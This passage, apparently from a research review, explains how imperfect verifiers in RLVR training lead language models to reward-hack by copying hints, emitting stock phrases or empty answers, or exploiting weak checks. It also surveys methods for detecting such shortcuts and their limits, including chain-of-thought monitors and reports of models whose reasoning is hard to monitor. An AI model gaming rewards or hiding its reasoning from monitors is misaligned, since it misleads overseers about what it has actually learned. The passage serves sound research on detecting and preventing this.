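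Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, show why one kind of random noise is especially mild. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of rollouts. Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 then become 0, 1, 1 and 1, so GRPO's advantages change sign, from +1.73 and −0.58 to −1.73 and +0.58. If this happens to one group in five, the reversed updates partly cancel the correct ones, and the average update keeps its direction but shrinks to 0.8 − 0.2, or 60%, of its normal size.

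With up to 20% of groups reversed, the model's score stayed within one point of the 89.0% it achieved with clean rewards. At 30% it was about two points lower, and at 40% it dropped substantially. Reversing individual rollouts lowered scores more than reversing whole groups. With 10% of rollouts reversed, the best score was 86.4%, compared with 90.0% for clean training. Most comparisons between types of noise used only one or two runs.

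Reward errors did more harm to other models. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of its rewards, although J was still 0.4. They also cite a study by El Mansouri and colleagues in which random reversals lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. El Mansouri and colleagues trained the models for a fixed period without GRPO's usual clipping, which may explain part of the loss.

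The result was different when Plesner and colleagues replaced random noise with an unreliable judge, a language model that predicted whether each program would pass its tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model finished at 86.9%, close to the 88.4% it reached with real tests. With a four-billion-parameter judge, it peaked early at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges recognised over 90% of correct results, but a larger share of the small judge's acceptances were wrong. The small judge's outcome looks like an accepted error spreading, although each judge had only one run and Plesner and colleagues didn't identify anything specific that the model was exploiting.

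### Are rejected correct answers worse?

*TinyV* emphasises the opposite mistake, rejecting correct answers, which can leave a group with no rewards and so no training signal. Suppose a model gets one sum in five right and writes four rollouts per problem. With a correct verifier, about 59% of groups contain both rewarded and unrewarded rollouts. If the verifier rejects half of the right answers at random, only about 34% do. The loss of signal is greatest early in training and on hard problems, where correct answers are rare.

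The cost can be real even if the model keeps improving. Gupta and Joshi report an average score of 51.8 for *TinyV*'s training with a rule-based verifier, compared with 54.5 when a second model rescued wrongly rejected answers. But for errors of equal size, the evidence doesn't clearly favour either side:

- In Rad and colleagues' experiments with J fixed at 0.3, accuracy was 16.0% when most errors were rejections and 14.6% when most were acceptances. It was 20.8% with no errors.
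- In Egashira and colleagues' experiments with random errors and J fixed at 0.5, accepting wrong answers was slightly worse for Qwen (82.2% against 84.1%), but rejecting right answers was clearly worse for OLMo (80.0% against 87.4%).

Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, but they point out that their method can't rank them. It applies each kind of error to a whole group at once, and swapping the two rates leaves the distribution of GRPO's advantages unchanged, apart from a penalty for bad formatting.

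The difference is much clearer for systematic errors. A model that learns to avoid a wrongful rejection goes back to earning rewards for correct answers, while one that learns to trigger a wrongful acceptance no longer needs correct answers. A rejection that the model can't avoid is still harmful, though. If the verifier rejects every answer in some subject, the model can't learn that subject.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

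Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, describe this process with two quantities. Acceptance, p, is the probability that a response earns the reward. The hacked share, q, is the fraction of accepted responses that are accepted errors, which they call hacks. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response, so the probability of a correct response is

correctness = p × (1 − q)

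If the verifier accepts 70% of responses and 30% of those are hacks, then correctness is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. Training raises p, which helps, but it may also raise q, which hurts. Over a short stretch of training, correctness falls when

p × (increase in q) > (1 − q) × (increase in p)

Suppose acceptance rises from 70% to 71%. Correctness goes up to about 49.3% if the hacked share rises by half a point, but down to about 48.3% if it rises by two points, even though the reward is the same in both cases.

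Moya and colleagues analyse an idealised form of training with continuous, exact updates. They prove that reward rises while correctness falls over some stretch of training if and only if the inequality holds at some moment (Proposition 3.1). Any such stretch shows that the verifier's reward and correctness are a hackable pair, as Skalse and colleagues define it. The inequality concerns whether training actually moves from the better behaviour to the worse one, which their definition does not cover.

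### What makes the hacked share grow

The reward for a hack is the same as for a correct response, so it isn't obvious why training should favour either. The answer depends on how the model's parameters link different responses. For each group of responses, Moya and colleagues take the direction in which the parameters would have to move to raise the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. Call these directions s_G for correct responses, s_H for hacks and s_N for rejected responses. The hacked share grows exactly when

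(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × |s_H − s_G|² > 0

provided that all three kinds of response have some chance of occurring (Proposition 3.2).

The second term is the hack bias. Hacks make up a fraction q of the accepted responses, so they contribute that fraction of the push from the reward. This term is never negative. If the directions stay the same, it grows as hacks become more common.

The first term, which they call leakage, can be positive or negative. It is positive if the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct responses. For example, suppose rejected responses often have no readable answer and hacks are the tidiest responses. Learning to write tidy answers then favours hacks most. If careful calculation instead separates correct responses from both hacks and rejected responses, learning it makes the leakage negative, and negative leakage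 can outweigh the hack bias.

Their simplest example has one prompt and three possible responses, one of each kind, whose probabilities depend on three separate scores. In this case, the leakage is −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so the hacked share grows only if it is already above one half. The table applies their equations to three starting points.

| Correct | Hack | Rejected | Hacked share | Next change in hacked share | Next change in correctness |
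|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 50% | 40% | falls | rises |
| 20% | 30% | 50% | 60% | rises | rises |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 89% | rises | falls |

In the middle row, hacks are already becoming more common relative to correct responses, but correctness still rises because both are replacing rejected responses. In the bottom row, few rejected responses are left, so hacks grow partly by replacing correct ones. An early improvement in correctness therefore doesn't show that the verifier is safe to keep using.

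Rad and colleagues found a similar winner-take-all pattern among correct responses. In their model, the type of correct response that starts out most common eventually displaces the others, even though all earn the same reward. If a verifier can't distinguish hacks from correct responses, it rewards them equally, so they compete in the same way.

In this three-response example, a rare hack would always lose to a more common correct response. But a neural network's responses share parameters instead of having separate scores, which can lower the starting share a hack needs to spread. Moya and colleagues simulated a small system with eight prompts and 48 possible responses to each, all controlled by the same four parameters. In one version, the leakage started at −1 and the hack bias at 4q, so the hacked share grew from any starting point above 25%. When hacks started at 30%, correctness improved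 for a while and then declined, even though correct responses initially outnumbered hacks by more than two to one. When hacks started at 10%, correctness improved throughout.

They then kept acceptance at two thirds and the hacked share at 30%, and changed only the features of the rejected responses:

| Leakage at the start | Hack bias at the start | Sum | Correctness as reward rose |
|---|---|---|---|
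| +1 | 1.2 | 2.2 | rose briefly, then fell |
| −1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | rose, then fell |
| −3 | 1.2 | −1.8 | rose throughout |

Measuring the verifier's error rates before training would not have distinguished these three cases. Egashira and colleagues had the same difficulty with their keywords, but the system here is simple enough to calculate exactly. The terms can also change as the model does, so a favourable sum at the start doesn't guarantee a good outcome.

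### Checking two digits out of twelve

Moya and colleagues also tested a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a task with a deliberately weak verifier. Each prompt gives a rule for replacing the digits 1 and 2 with pairs of digits, followed by six digits to convert. For instance, if 1 becomes 21 and 2 becomes 12, then 122112 becomes 211212212112. A response is correct only if all twelve digits are right, but the verifier checks only the last two.

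They trained the model with GRPO for 20 rounds of 16 responses each and tested it on new combinations of rules and digits. The figures are averages over five runs.

| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the verifier | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Fully correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Hacked share of accepted responses | 56.2% | 97.8% |

Correct answers almost disappeared after only 320 responses, and all five runs showed the same three changes. A second starting model, whose earlier training used a different mixture of examples, fell from 31.2% correct to 0.5%.

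The experiment made hacking unusually easy. Every prompt contained a hint with the right final pair and at least one mistake in the first ten digits, so a model could earn the reward by copying the hint. Moya and colleagues had also taught the model to copy hints before GRPO, by training it on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints (30% of the examples) and rejected answers. As a result, more than half of its accepted responses were hacks from the start of GRPO. The result shows how quickly training can amplify an established hack, but not how a model would discover one.

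Copying probably had another advantage. An attempt to convert all six digits can go wrong at the end and earn nothing, while a copied hint earns the reward as long as the model copies the last pair correctly. Moya and colleagues sort responses by their results, so a failed attempt at the real task counts as a rejected response and not as part of the correct group. If such failures were common, copying would have had the higher task-advantage ratio even though a correct answer and a hack earn the same reward. (When the researchers added correctness labels for some of the accepted responses, correctness rose instead.)

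The Countdown-Code experiments are better evidence that a rare hack can take over, because very few of the examples the models imitated involved tampering. Models have also discovered accepted errors without such examples. Gupta and Joshi describe a run by Zhao and colleagues in which the judge tended to accept responses that opened with a stock reasoning phrase. By the end, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". In mathematics training by Li and colleagues, 5 of 10 runs with different random seeds collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers that the judge accepted. In those runs, the behavior became fixed within about 170 steps. The other five didn't collapse, so whether an accepted error spreads can depend partly on chance.

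## How to tell which procedure a model has learned

In the digit-replacement experiment of Moya and colleagues, nearly every response ended up passing the verifier's check of the last two digits, but almost none had all twelve digits right. If only the last two digits had mattered, the same training run would have been a success. The rewards and updates would have been identical, so we can't tell from them whether the run succeeded.

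### What the training record leaves open

Moya and colleagues prove three results of this kind. They consider a monitor, meaning any program that looks for accepted errors, and give it the full training record. This includes every prompt, response and reward, as well as the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients at every step. The argument compares two imaginary training runs:

1. Both runs start from the same model and use the same verifier, prompts and random choices. In run A, every response that the verifier accepts is correct. In run B, some of them are wrong.
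2. The two models write the same first response and get the same reward, because the verifier follows the same rule in both runs.
3. The same reward produces the same update, so the models are still identical at the second step and, by the same reasoning, at every later one.
4. A monitor that reads only the record therefore gives the same verdict on both runs. An alarm is a false alarm in run A, and silence misses the errors in run B.

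Adding randomness to the monitor doesn't help, because its chance of raising an alarm in run B still equals its chance of a false alarm in run A.

Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong doesn't reveal which ones. Suppose the verifier accepts four responses, two correct and two wrong. The record is the same whether the first two or the last two are correct, so whatever label the monitor gives the first response is wrong in one of those cases. For the same reason, no update based on the record alone is guaranteed to make errors rarer without also making correct responses rarer. Suppressing the last two responses reduces errors in one case and correct responses in the other.

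The penalty for drifting from a reference model has this limit too, because it restricts how far the model moves but not in which direction. Even the restriction on distance can be very loose. In Moya and colleagues' idealised training, a model that starts at the reference and has 70% of its responses accepted can drift by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most 0.3/β, where β is the weight of the penalty. The probability of an accepted error can then change by at most the square root of half that drift. With β = 0.001, this bound is about 12, which has no effect because a probability can't change by more than 1. Guaranteeing a change of at most ten percentage points would require a β of at least 15.

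These results rule out a guarantee that holds for every possible definition of a correct response, but a monitor can still succeed on a particular task. For example, knowing that a bare "{" can't be the answer to an arithmetic problem excludes many of those definitions. The record includes the model's parameters, which determine how it responds to any input, but not information about how it should respond. Every method for identifying a learned procedure has to get that information from knowledge of the task or from an assumption about how shortcuts behave.

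### Inputs on which two procedures give different answers

For tasks with a known algorithm, the most direct way to tell which procedure a model has learned is to test it on a new input where the algorithm and a suspected shortcut give different answers. Alam and Rastogi's experiments on increasing subsequences left open whether the model was using a rule of thumb or a faulty version of the algorithm. A small test of this kind could help answer that.

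One plausible rule of thumb is to report the length of the longest stretch of neighbouring rows where each value exceeds the one before. Another is to start at the smallest value and take each later value that is larger than the last one taken. Both give the right length for Alam and Rastogi's five-row example, but they can give different lengths when the same numbers are reordered.

| List | Patience sorting (correct) | Longest unbroken rise | Start at the smallest |
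|---|---|---|---|
| 797, 476, 335, 452, 606 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 335, 797, 452, 476, 606 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

In the second list, the best subsequence is 335, 452, 476, 606. The longest run of adjacent increasing numbers is 452, 476, 606. The last rule selects 335 and 797, then cannot add another number.

A single answer of 4 could be a lucky guess, so the test needs several such lists. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model following one of the first two procedures gives that procedure's answer 80% of the time and the other's answer 10% of the time. Each list on which the model gives patience sorting's answer then multiplies the odds that it follows that procedure by eight, and three such lists multiply them by 512. Lists like the first one leave the odds unchanged, however many of them the model solves.

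There are several ways to find inputs that separate procedures:

- **Longer instances** are easy to generate, but a fall in accuracy is ambiguous. A model that runs the right algorithm and handles each row correctly 99% of the time will get through 16 rows without a mistake 85% of the time, but through 100 rows only 37% of the time. The wrong answers are more informative than the accuracy, because a model that uses a shortcut will tend to give the shortcut's answer.
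- **Altered rules** test whether the model can adapt its procedure. If each value has to exceed the last by at least 100, the answer for the second list drops from 4 to 3. But a model could know the original algorithm perfectly and still fail to adapt it.
- **Adversarial cases** target one suspected shortcut, like the long activity at 04:00 that defeats the start-time rule. These are the most informative, but someone has to suspect the shortcut first. Renaming the trains in Helff and colleagues' puzzles is a test of this kind.

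The best experimental example uses misleading hints. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with the correct answer placed before the question, disguised as a problem number. They then replaced that answer with a wrong one to see which responses had depended on it. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) applied the same test to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In the programming version, the prompt contained a complete solution.

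| Measure | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with hints: right when the hint is right | 67.9% | 81.9% |
| Trained with hints: right whether the hint is right or wrong | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| Trained without hints: right whether the hint is right or wrong | 48.4% | 36.5% |

The models trained with hints depended on the hint for most of their success. The test can misclassify individual responses, though. If a model solves a problem honestly 60% of the time and gets one attempt with each hint, it will fail by chance with the wrong hint in 40% of the cases where it honestly succeeds with the right one. A wrong hint could also distract a model that would otherwise have reasoned correctly.

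These tests compare only procedures that someone has thought of. They can't distinguish two correct algorithms, such as patience sorting and dynamic programming, because both give the right answer on every list. A model may also switch procedures on unfamiliar inputs, as Pang and Wang's did, so a test with unusual inputs may not show which procedure it uses on ordinary ones.

### Reading the reasoning

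The written reasoning may reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. A program can check the reasoning if it follows a fixed format, as in Valmeekam and colleagues' mazes. Otherwise, a person or another language model has to read it, as the judge does for CoT-Pass@K.

Wang and colleagues gave their judge, a chain-of-thought monitor, a list of questions, such as whether the steps were logical, whether the answer seemed guessed, and whether the response used information from outside the question. The monitor labelled each response as genuine, hacking or unclear. The researchers scored the monitor by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if the monitor catches most of the shortcuts and most of the responses it flags are shortcuts. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with hints, a 72-billion-parameter monitor levelled off at about 0.7 in mathematics. In programming, a 32-billion-parameter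 monitor stayed below 0.1.

A model's written reasoning can hide the procedure it used but also contain clues to it. In one example, the question asks how many carrots a chess knight can earn by moving around a board, and the number 0 appears before the question. The model calculates that the knight earns 128 carrots and pays 126 in rent, which leaves 2. It then writes that the knight always pays more than it earns, and answers 0. The response never mentions the 0 before the question, but a careful reader would notice the contradiction.

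Other shortcuts leave no such contradiction in the reasoning. In another experiment, the verifier accepted either the right answer or any negative number, so a model could work through the problem normally and then put a minus sign in front of the result. The monitor did especially badly on some of these responses, although recomputing the reward with a correct verifier would have exposed them immediately.

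Reading a model's reasoning works better when the shortcut takes some work. When Wang and colleagues disguised the answer as a calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12, the model had to write out the calculation to use it, and the large monitor could catch this. For the same reason, a small model that sorts ten activities by start time probably has to write down the sorted list, where a reader can see that the order is wrong.

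But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. With newer models, it is therefore riskier to assume that a long shortcut will appear in the text.

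### Cutting the reasoning short

Wang and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require trusting the model's stated reasoning. It relies on the idea that a shortcut usually takes less work than doing the task. If a model has copied the answer from a hint, it should be able to give that answer long before the end of its reasoning.

Their method, called TRACE, cuts a response off at several points and forces the model to answer immediately. In mathematics, they sampled five answers at each point and recorded the average reward. Plotting the reward against the share of the reasoning kept gives a curve, and the TRACE score is the area under it. Here are two invented responses:

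| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the answer | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Copies the hint | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |

A response counts as a shortcut if its score is higher than the model's average score before reinforcement learning.

On the 3-billion-parameter model trained with hints, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0 in mathematics and about 0.6 in programming, well above the monitors. Its F1 also quickly rose above 0.8 when only part of the training data contained a loophole (hints in about a quarter of the problems, or a faulty verifier for half of them). TRACE detected the minus-sign trick too, because the model already gave negative answers when interrupted early.

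TRACE uses only the model and the verifier that trained it, so by the argument of Moya and colleagues, it can't detect errors without some further assumption. It makes two: that the shortcut needs less reasoning than the task, and that the model wasn't already taking shortcuts before training. There are several situations in which these assumptions fail or the score means something else:

- A model may know the answer to an easy problem and keep writing anyway, which raises its score although it hasn't cheated.
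- A starting model that already copies hints raises the threshold, so the test misses more of the later copying.
- A response with no reasoning leaves nothing to cut. One small model learned to skip its reasoning in the programming experiments, and Wang and colleagues had to leave it out.
- A shortcut can take as much work as the right algorithm. Sorting activities by start time takes the same number of steps as sorting them by finish time, so TRACE should give both about the same score.

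The last of these matters most for tasks like scheduling. TRACE is good at detecting when a model had its answer too early, but it can't distinguish two procedures of similar length. A high score also doesn't prove that the procedure is bad, because the model may have done a sound calculation internally. Yu and colleagues' similar measurement has the same limitation.

Wang and colleagues also report that TRACE can find unknown loopholes. They split responses into two groups by score and asked a language model to compare the groups. It identified the answers disguised as problem numbers, but their prompt had told it that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question. The scores separated the two kinds of response well, but the result is weak evidence that the method would find a loophole nobody had described.

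### Gradient fingerprints

The second Wang paper, by a team that overlaps with the first, looks for shortcuts in a model's gradients. For any prompt and response, one can calculate how the parameters would have to change to make that response more likely. Wang, Pham and colleagues expected these changes to look different for shortcuts and honest solutions, even where the text looks the same. Their method, GRIFT, works as follows:

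1. It picks the five layers of the network that change the model's internal representation most and attaches a small set of adjustable parameters to each.
2. It calculates the gradient of the response's log-probability for those parameters only, compresses it to 1,024 numbers and scales it to a standard length. This is the fingerprint.
3. It sorts the fingerprints into two clusters.
4. An expert, played by a strong language model, reads the 16 responses nearest the centre of each cluster. The cluster with more honest responses becomes the honest one.
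5. Each response gets a score based on its distance from the two centres.

If d_h and d_s are the squared distances to the honest and shortcut centres, the score is

S = exp(−d_s) / (exp(−d_h) + exp(−d_s))

A response with d_s = 0.4 and d_h = 1.0 scores about 0.65, so it probably belongs with the shortcuts. (The paper's introduction describes the score the other way round, as higher for honest responses, but the formula makes it higher for shortcuts.)

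According to the paper, GRIFT reached an F1 of around 0.8 on both programming and multiple-choice logic questions from law school admission tests. TRACE reached around 0.6 on both, and the monitor scored 0.1 on programming and 0.4 on logic. In mathematics, GRIFT detected hint-copying from the earliest checkpoints, when the other two methods scored at most 0.53 and 0.43. Clustering gradients worked better than clustering the text or the model's internal representations at most stages of training.

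The logic result is less impressive than it looks. GPT-5 produced the reference labels by reading the responses and judging whether the reasoning was sound, so it would have scored extremely well as a monitor, but the comparison used the much weaker Qwen2.5-72B. The mathematics and programming results are better evidence because their labels came from the wrong-hint test.

The programming clusters were also far from pure. The expert called 94% to 100% of the responses in the honest cluster genuine, but only 55% to 59% were genuine by the wrong-hint test. The expert had still picked the better cluster, since about 9% of the responses in the other were genuine by that test. But GRIFT can place a response in the honest cluster even when it isn't honest.

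GRIFT also gets worse when nearly all responses are shortcuts. In mathematics, its F1 fell once shortcuts exceeded about 90% of responses, because the clustering method tends to form groups of similar size, so it splits the majority. On the logic questions, a third cluster appeared late in training, and forcing the responses into two groups lowered the score. The method therefore suits the early part of a training run, when developers can still intervene.

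Gradients are part of the training record that Moya and colleagues allow their monitor to see, so we can't tell from the fingerprints alone which cluster is honest. The expert determines that by reading 32 responses. GRIFT's advantage is that it extends these few judgements to thousands of responses, but it fails if both clusters fool the expert.

### What a model does internally

All these methods infer the procedure from inputs, text or summary measurements, whereas interpretability research tries to observe it in the network. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Researchers identified features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts, and traced how these features affected one another.

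They found two paths working in parallel. One estimated the sum, and the other computed its last digit. Together, these results determine the exact answer. For instance, if the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97 and the second gives a last digit of 5, the sum must be 95.

When asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing it. The example shows that a model's description of its procedure can be wrong even when there is no cheating to hide, since the parallel method gives the right answer.

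With the same tools, the researchers found both accurate and inaccurate reasoning. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, they saw features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When it claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, they found no evidence of any calculation. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted answer.

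Researchers can also change an intermediate step and see whether the answer changes with it. When Claude was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first activated features for Texas and then answered Austin. When researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered Sacramento. This is much stronger evidence than finding the Texas features alone, because it shows that the model used them. Researchers could run a similar experiment on scheduling by changing the model's internal order of activities and checking whether it then picks different ones.

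That would be difficult with these tools. Anthropic reported in 2025 that the tools captured only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and could introduce artefacts. Understanding the result for a prompt of tens of words took a few hours of human work, and a schedule with 16 activities and a page of reasoning is far longer. The small networks that Allchin and that Mylonas and Spyropoulos studied were easier to test because the researchers knew which intermediate states to look for.

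Since then, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's turn towards solving specific safety problems directly. A year later, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic, with more work on monitoring what models don't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

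A newer tool translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a pattern of activity in words and another to reconstruct the pattern from the description. If the reconstruction is good, the description must have preserved much of the information in the pattern. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they used the tool to find cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

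The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their audit findings with independent methods. Lindsey says that such tools already help to monitor Anthropic's models but aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. As of late 2026, interpretability can support a claim that a model used a particular fact or hint, especially if changing the internal activity changes the answer, but identifying a complete algorithm in a long response is much harder.

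### Comparing the methods on three models

The differences are easiest to see with three imaginary models that all answer a set of training schedules correctly. The first copies a leaked answer. The second sorts by start time and says so in its written working. The third runs the right algorithm internally but writes unrelated working. The table gives the expected result from each method.

| Method | Copies a leaked answer | Sorts by start time | Right algorithm, unrelated working |
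|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs that separate procedures | Fails when the leaked answer is wrong | Fails when an early activity runs long | Passes |
| Reading the reasoning | Often looks honest | Shows the wrong sorting rule | Looks like a shortcut |
| TRACE | High score | Normal score | High score |
| GRIFT | Usually in the shortcut cluster | Unknown | Unknown |
| Interpretability | Could show that the leak determines the answer | Hard to trace at this length | Could reveal that the working isn't used |

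Testing a model on inputs for which different procedures give different answers is most useful to someone who needs correct answers on new problems, and it requires no access to the model's internals. It doesn't reveal that the third model's written working is misleading, which matters to anyone who relies on that working. The tester must also already suspect a particular procedure. For the second model, a reader who notices the wrong sorting rule can use a schedule with an activity from 04:00 to 11:00 to test whether the model actually follows that rule.

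## How to change the reward or the data so that the procedure is learned

Once a test has shown that a model sorts activities by start time, its designers can add training problems on which that rule fails. In the invented example from earlier, the start-time rule earned an average reward of 0.9, and the textbook algorithm, carried out with some mistakes, earned 0.8. Suppose the designers add schedules in which an activity from 04:00 to 11:00 always makes the rule fail, while the algorithm still earns 0.8. If these schedules make up a share x of the training set, the rule earns 0.9 × (1 − x) on average. This is below 0.8 when x is above 1/9, or about 11%, so training then favours the algorithm.

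Several remedies from the earlier experiments take about as little effort. Training on easy problems helped models learn to trace a chain of dependencies, training on problems with a single solution got them to derive their answers again, and renaming the trains stopped them from earning the reward by listing names. A verifier can also check the schedule instead of the count, or test a solution's properties instead of comparing it with one stored answer. None of these remedies requires anyone to read the model's working, but the designers have to know which shortcut to block or which property to test, and for many tasks they don't know this.

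### Leaving the answer out of the update

Because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, training can make an answer more likely directly, without improving the working that should lead to it. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prevent this by excluding the tokens inside the answer box from the update. The reward still depends on the answer, but the update uses only the working and the formatting around the answer.

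One method, designed for training without reference answers, rewards a response more when other responses to the same problem agree with it. If five of eight responses answer 12 and three answer 15, each 12 earns 5/8 and each 15 earns 3/8, plus a bonus for putting the answer in a readable box. To get more votes with little extra compute, the method also shows the model two of its own solutions at a time and asks for a short answer to the original problem.

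A model can earn the full reward for agreement by always giving the same answer. When Ye and colleagues trained models by ordinary majority voting, the models came to give one answer to whole batches of different problems. Masking the answer prevented this, even over ten passes through the training data. With partial masking, training stayed stable when the answer tokens received a quarter of the usual update, but got slowly worse at a half and collapsed quickly at three quarters.

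Qwen2.5-7B averaged 29.5% on nine benchmarks before training. After training, it averaged 41.4% with majority voting, 42.2% with the full method without the mask, 43.3% with the full method, and 43.9% with reference answers. These averages overstate how well the weaker methods did, because Ye and colleagues used the best saved copy of any model that later collapsed. On Llama-3.2-3B, the full method beat majority voting by only 0.3 points.

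It isn't clear that masking would help with an ordinary answer-matching reward. Giving the same answer to every problem gets very little reward when the verifier has canonical answers, so the main failure that masking prevents hardly arises. Ye and colleagues also measured accuracy but not whether the reasoning was sound. A model can still state its answer in the last line of its working, just before the box, which the mask doesn't cover, so training would still make an unjustified jump to the right answer more likely.

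### Auditing some of the accepted responses

Moya and colleagues showed that the training record alone is not enough to reliably identify wrong responses that the verifier accepted. An audit supplies the missing information by having a person, or a slower and more reliable program, examine an accepted response and label it correct or wrong.

The simplest way to use these labels is to estimate the direction h that moves the parameters toward more accepted errors, and then move them the opposite way. But correct responses and accepted errors can have a lot in common. In the digit-replacement task, both are well formatted and end with the right two digits, so making the errors rarer may also make correct responses rarer.

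Their method, projected audit correction, first removes the part of h that would change how often the verifier accepts a response. If g is the direction that raises acceptance fastest, the correction is

v = h − (g·h / |g|²) × g

and each training step includes a push against v. Take a model with two parameters, g = (2, 0) and h = (1, 3). Then g·h is 2 and |g|² is 4, so v = (1, 3) − 0.5 × (2, 0) = (0, 3). The correction moves only the second parameter, which has no immediate effect on acceptance.

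If the verifier never rejects a correct response, a small correction that lowers the rate of accepted errors by one percentage point without changing the overall acceptance rate must raise the rate of correct responses by one point.

Auditors can check a random quarter of the accepted responses instead of all of them, and count each error they find four times. This makes the estimate of h noisier but still right on average. The results below are for the digit-replacement task, averaged over five runs.

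| Training | Accepted responses audited | Fully correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | none | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | none | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With projected correction | all | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With projected correction | half | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| With projected correction | a quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| With unprojected correction | all | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| With unprojected correction | a quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |

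The projection mainly sped up learning. With full audits, 85.0% of responses were correct after five rounds with the projection, compared with 65.6% without it. But the simpler correction ended slightly higher, so the projection isn't what made the audits work.

Full auditing is close to training directly on the correct labels, so its success isn't surprising. The runs with a quarter of the audits are more interesting, because they needed only 72 labels on average. But accepted errors were very common in this task from the start. If only 1% of accepted responses were wrong, 72 random audits would find none of them about half the time.

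The theorem behind the method also assumes that the audits cover every accepted error the model produces, that the labels are correct, and that the correction stays strong enough throughout training. Random auditing can in principle reach any accepted response. In a small simulation, Moya and colleagues instead audited a set of responses chosen in advance that included only a small share of the errors, and accepted errors remained common.

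The auditors in this experiment judge only the final digits, not the intermediate replacements. By the same standard, an auditor would pass a good schedule that the model found with the start-time rule. The mathematics does not require this standard, though. If auditors also labelled a response as wrong when it used the wrong procedure, the same correction would discourage shortcuts, provided that the auditors could recognise them.

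### Grading whole solutions with a rubric

A rubric is a marking scheme. For a scheduling problem, it might give some credit for listing the activities in order of finish time, some for skipping the ones that overlap, and the rest for the right count. A language model scores each solution against the rubric, and the score becomes the reward. A person or another model has to write a rubric for every problem, but each rubric can then be used to score any number of responses.

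Mang and colleagues, who described Miracle Steps, trained a model in this way, with scores between 0 and 1. Miracle Steps were 71% less frequent than with a reward for answers alone. The model's verified score on AIME 2024, which counts only sound solutions, was 62.6%, up from 26.7%.

This large improvement shows that answer-only training had left a lot of sound reasoning unlearned. But a language model judged the reasoning in both training and evaluation, so, as with Wen and colleagues' results, the trained model may partly have learned to write what a judge accepts. Some human checking would make the result more convincing.

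### Checking each step

The debate about whether to reward answers (outcome supervision) or steps (process supervision) is older than RLVR. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first comprehensive comparison of the two in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), using the GSM8K word problems.

The experiments used a model with 70 billion parameters. One version learned from whichever of its own solutions reached the right answer, and another learned to imitate solutions written by people. Human annotators then checked solutions with right answers for wrong steps. In the last three rows of the table, a reward model scored the solutions.

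| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by final answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Selected by a reward model that learned from final answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then the same kind of reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then a reward model that learned from step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two versions got almost the same number of answers right, but the one that learned from final answers made more mistakes in its reasoning. In one problem, a man uses six face masks a day, and the model had to find how many he uses every two days. It wrote that there are two days in a day, multiplied 6 by 2 and correctly answered 12.

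The percentages for wrong steps are rough. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both annotators had to agree that a step was wrong, and 31.7% if one annotator's judgment was enough.

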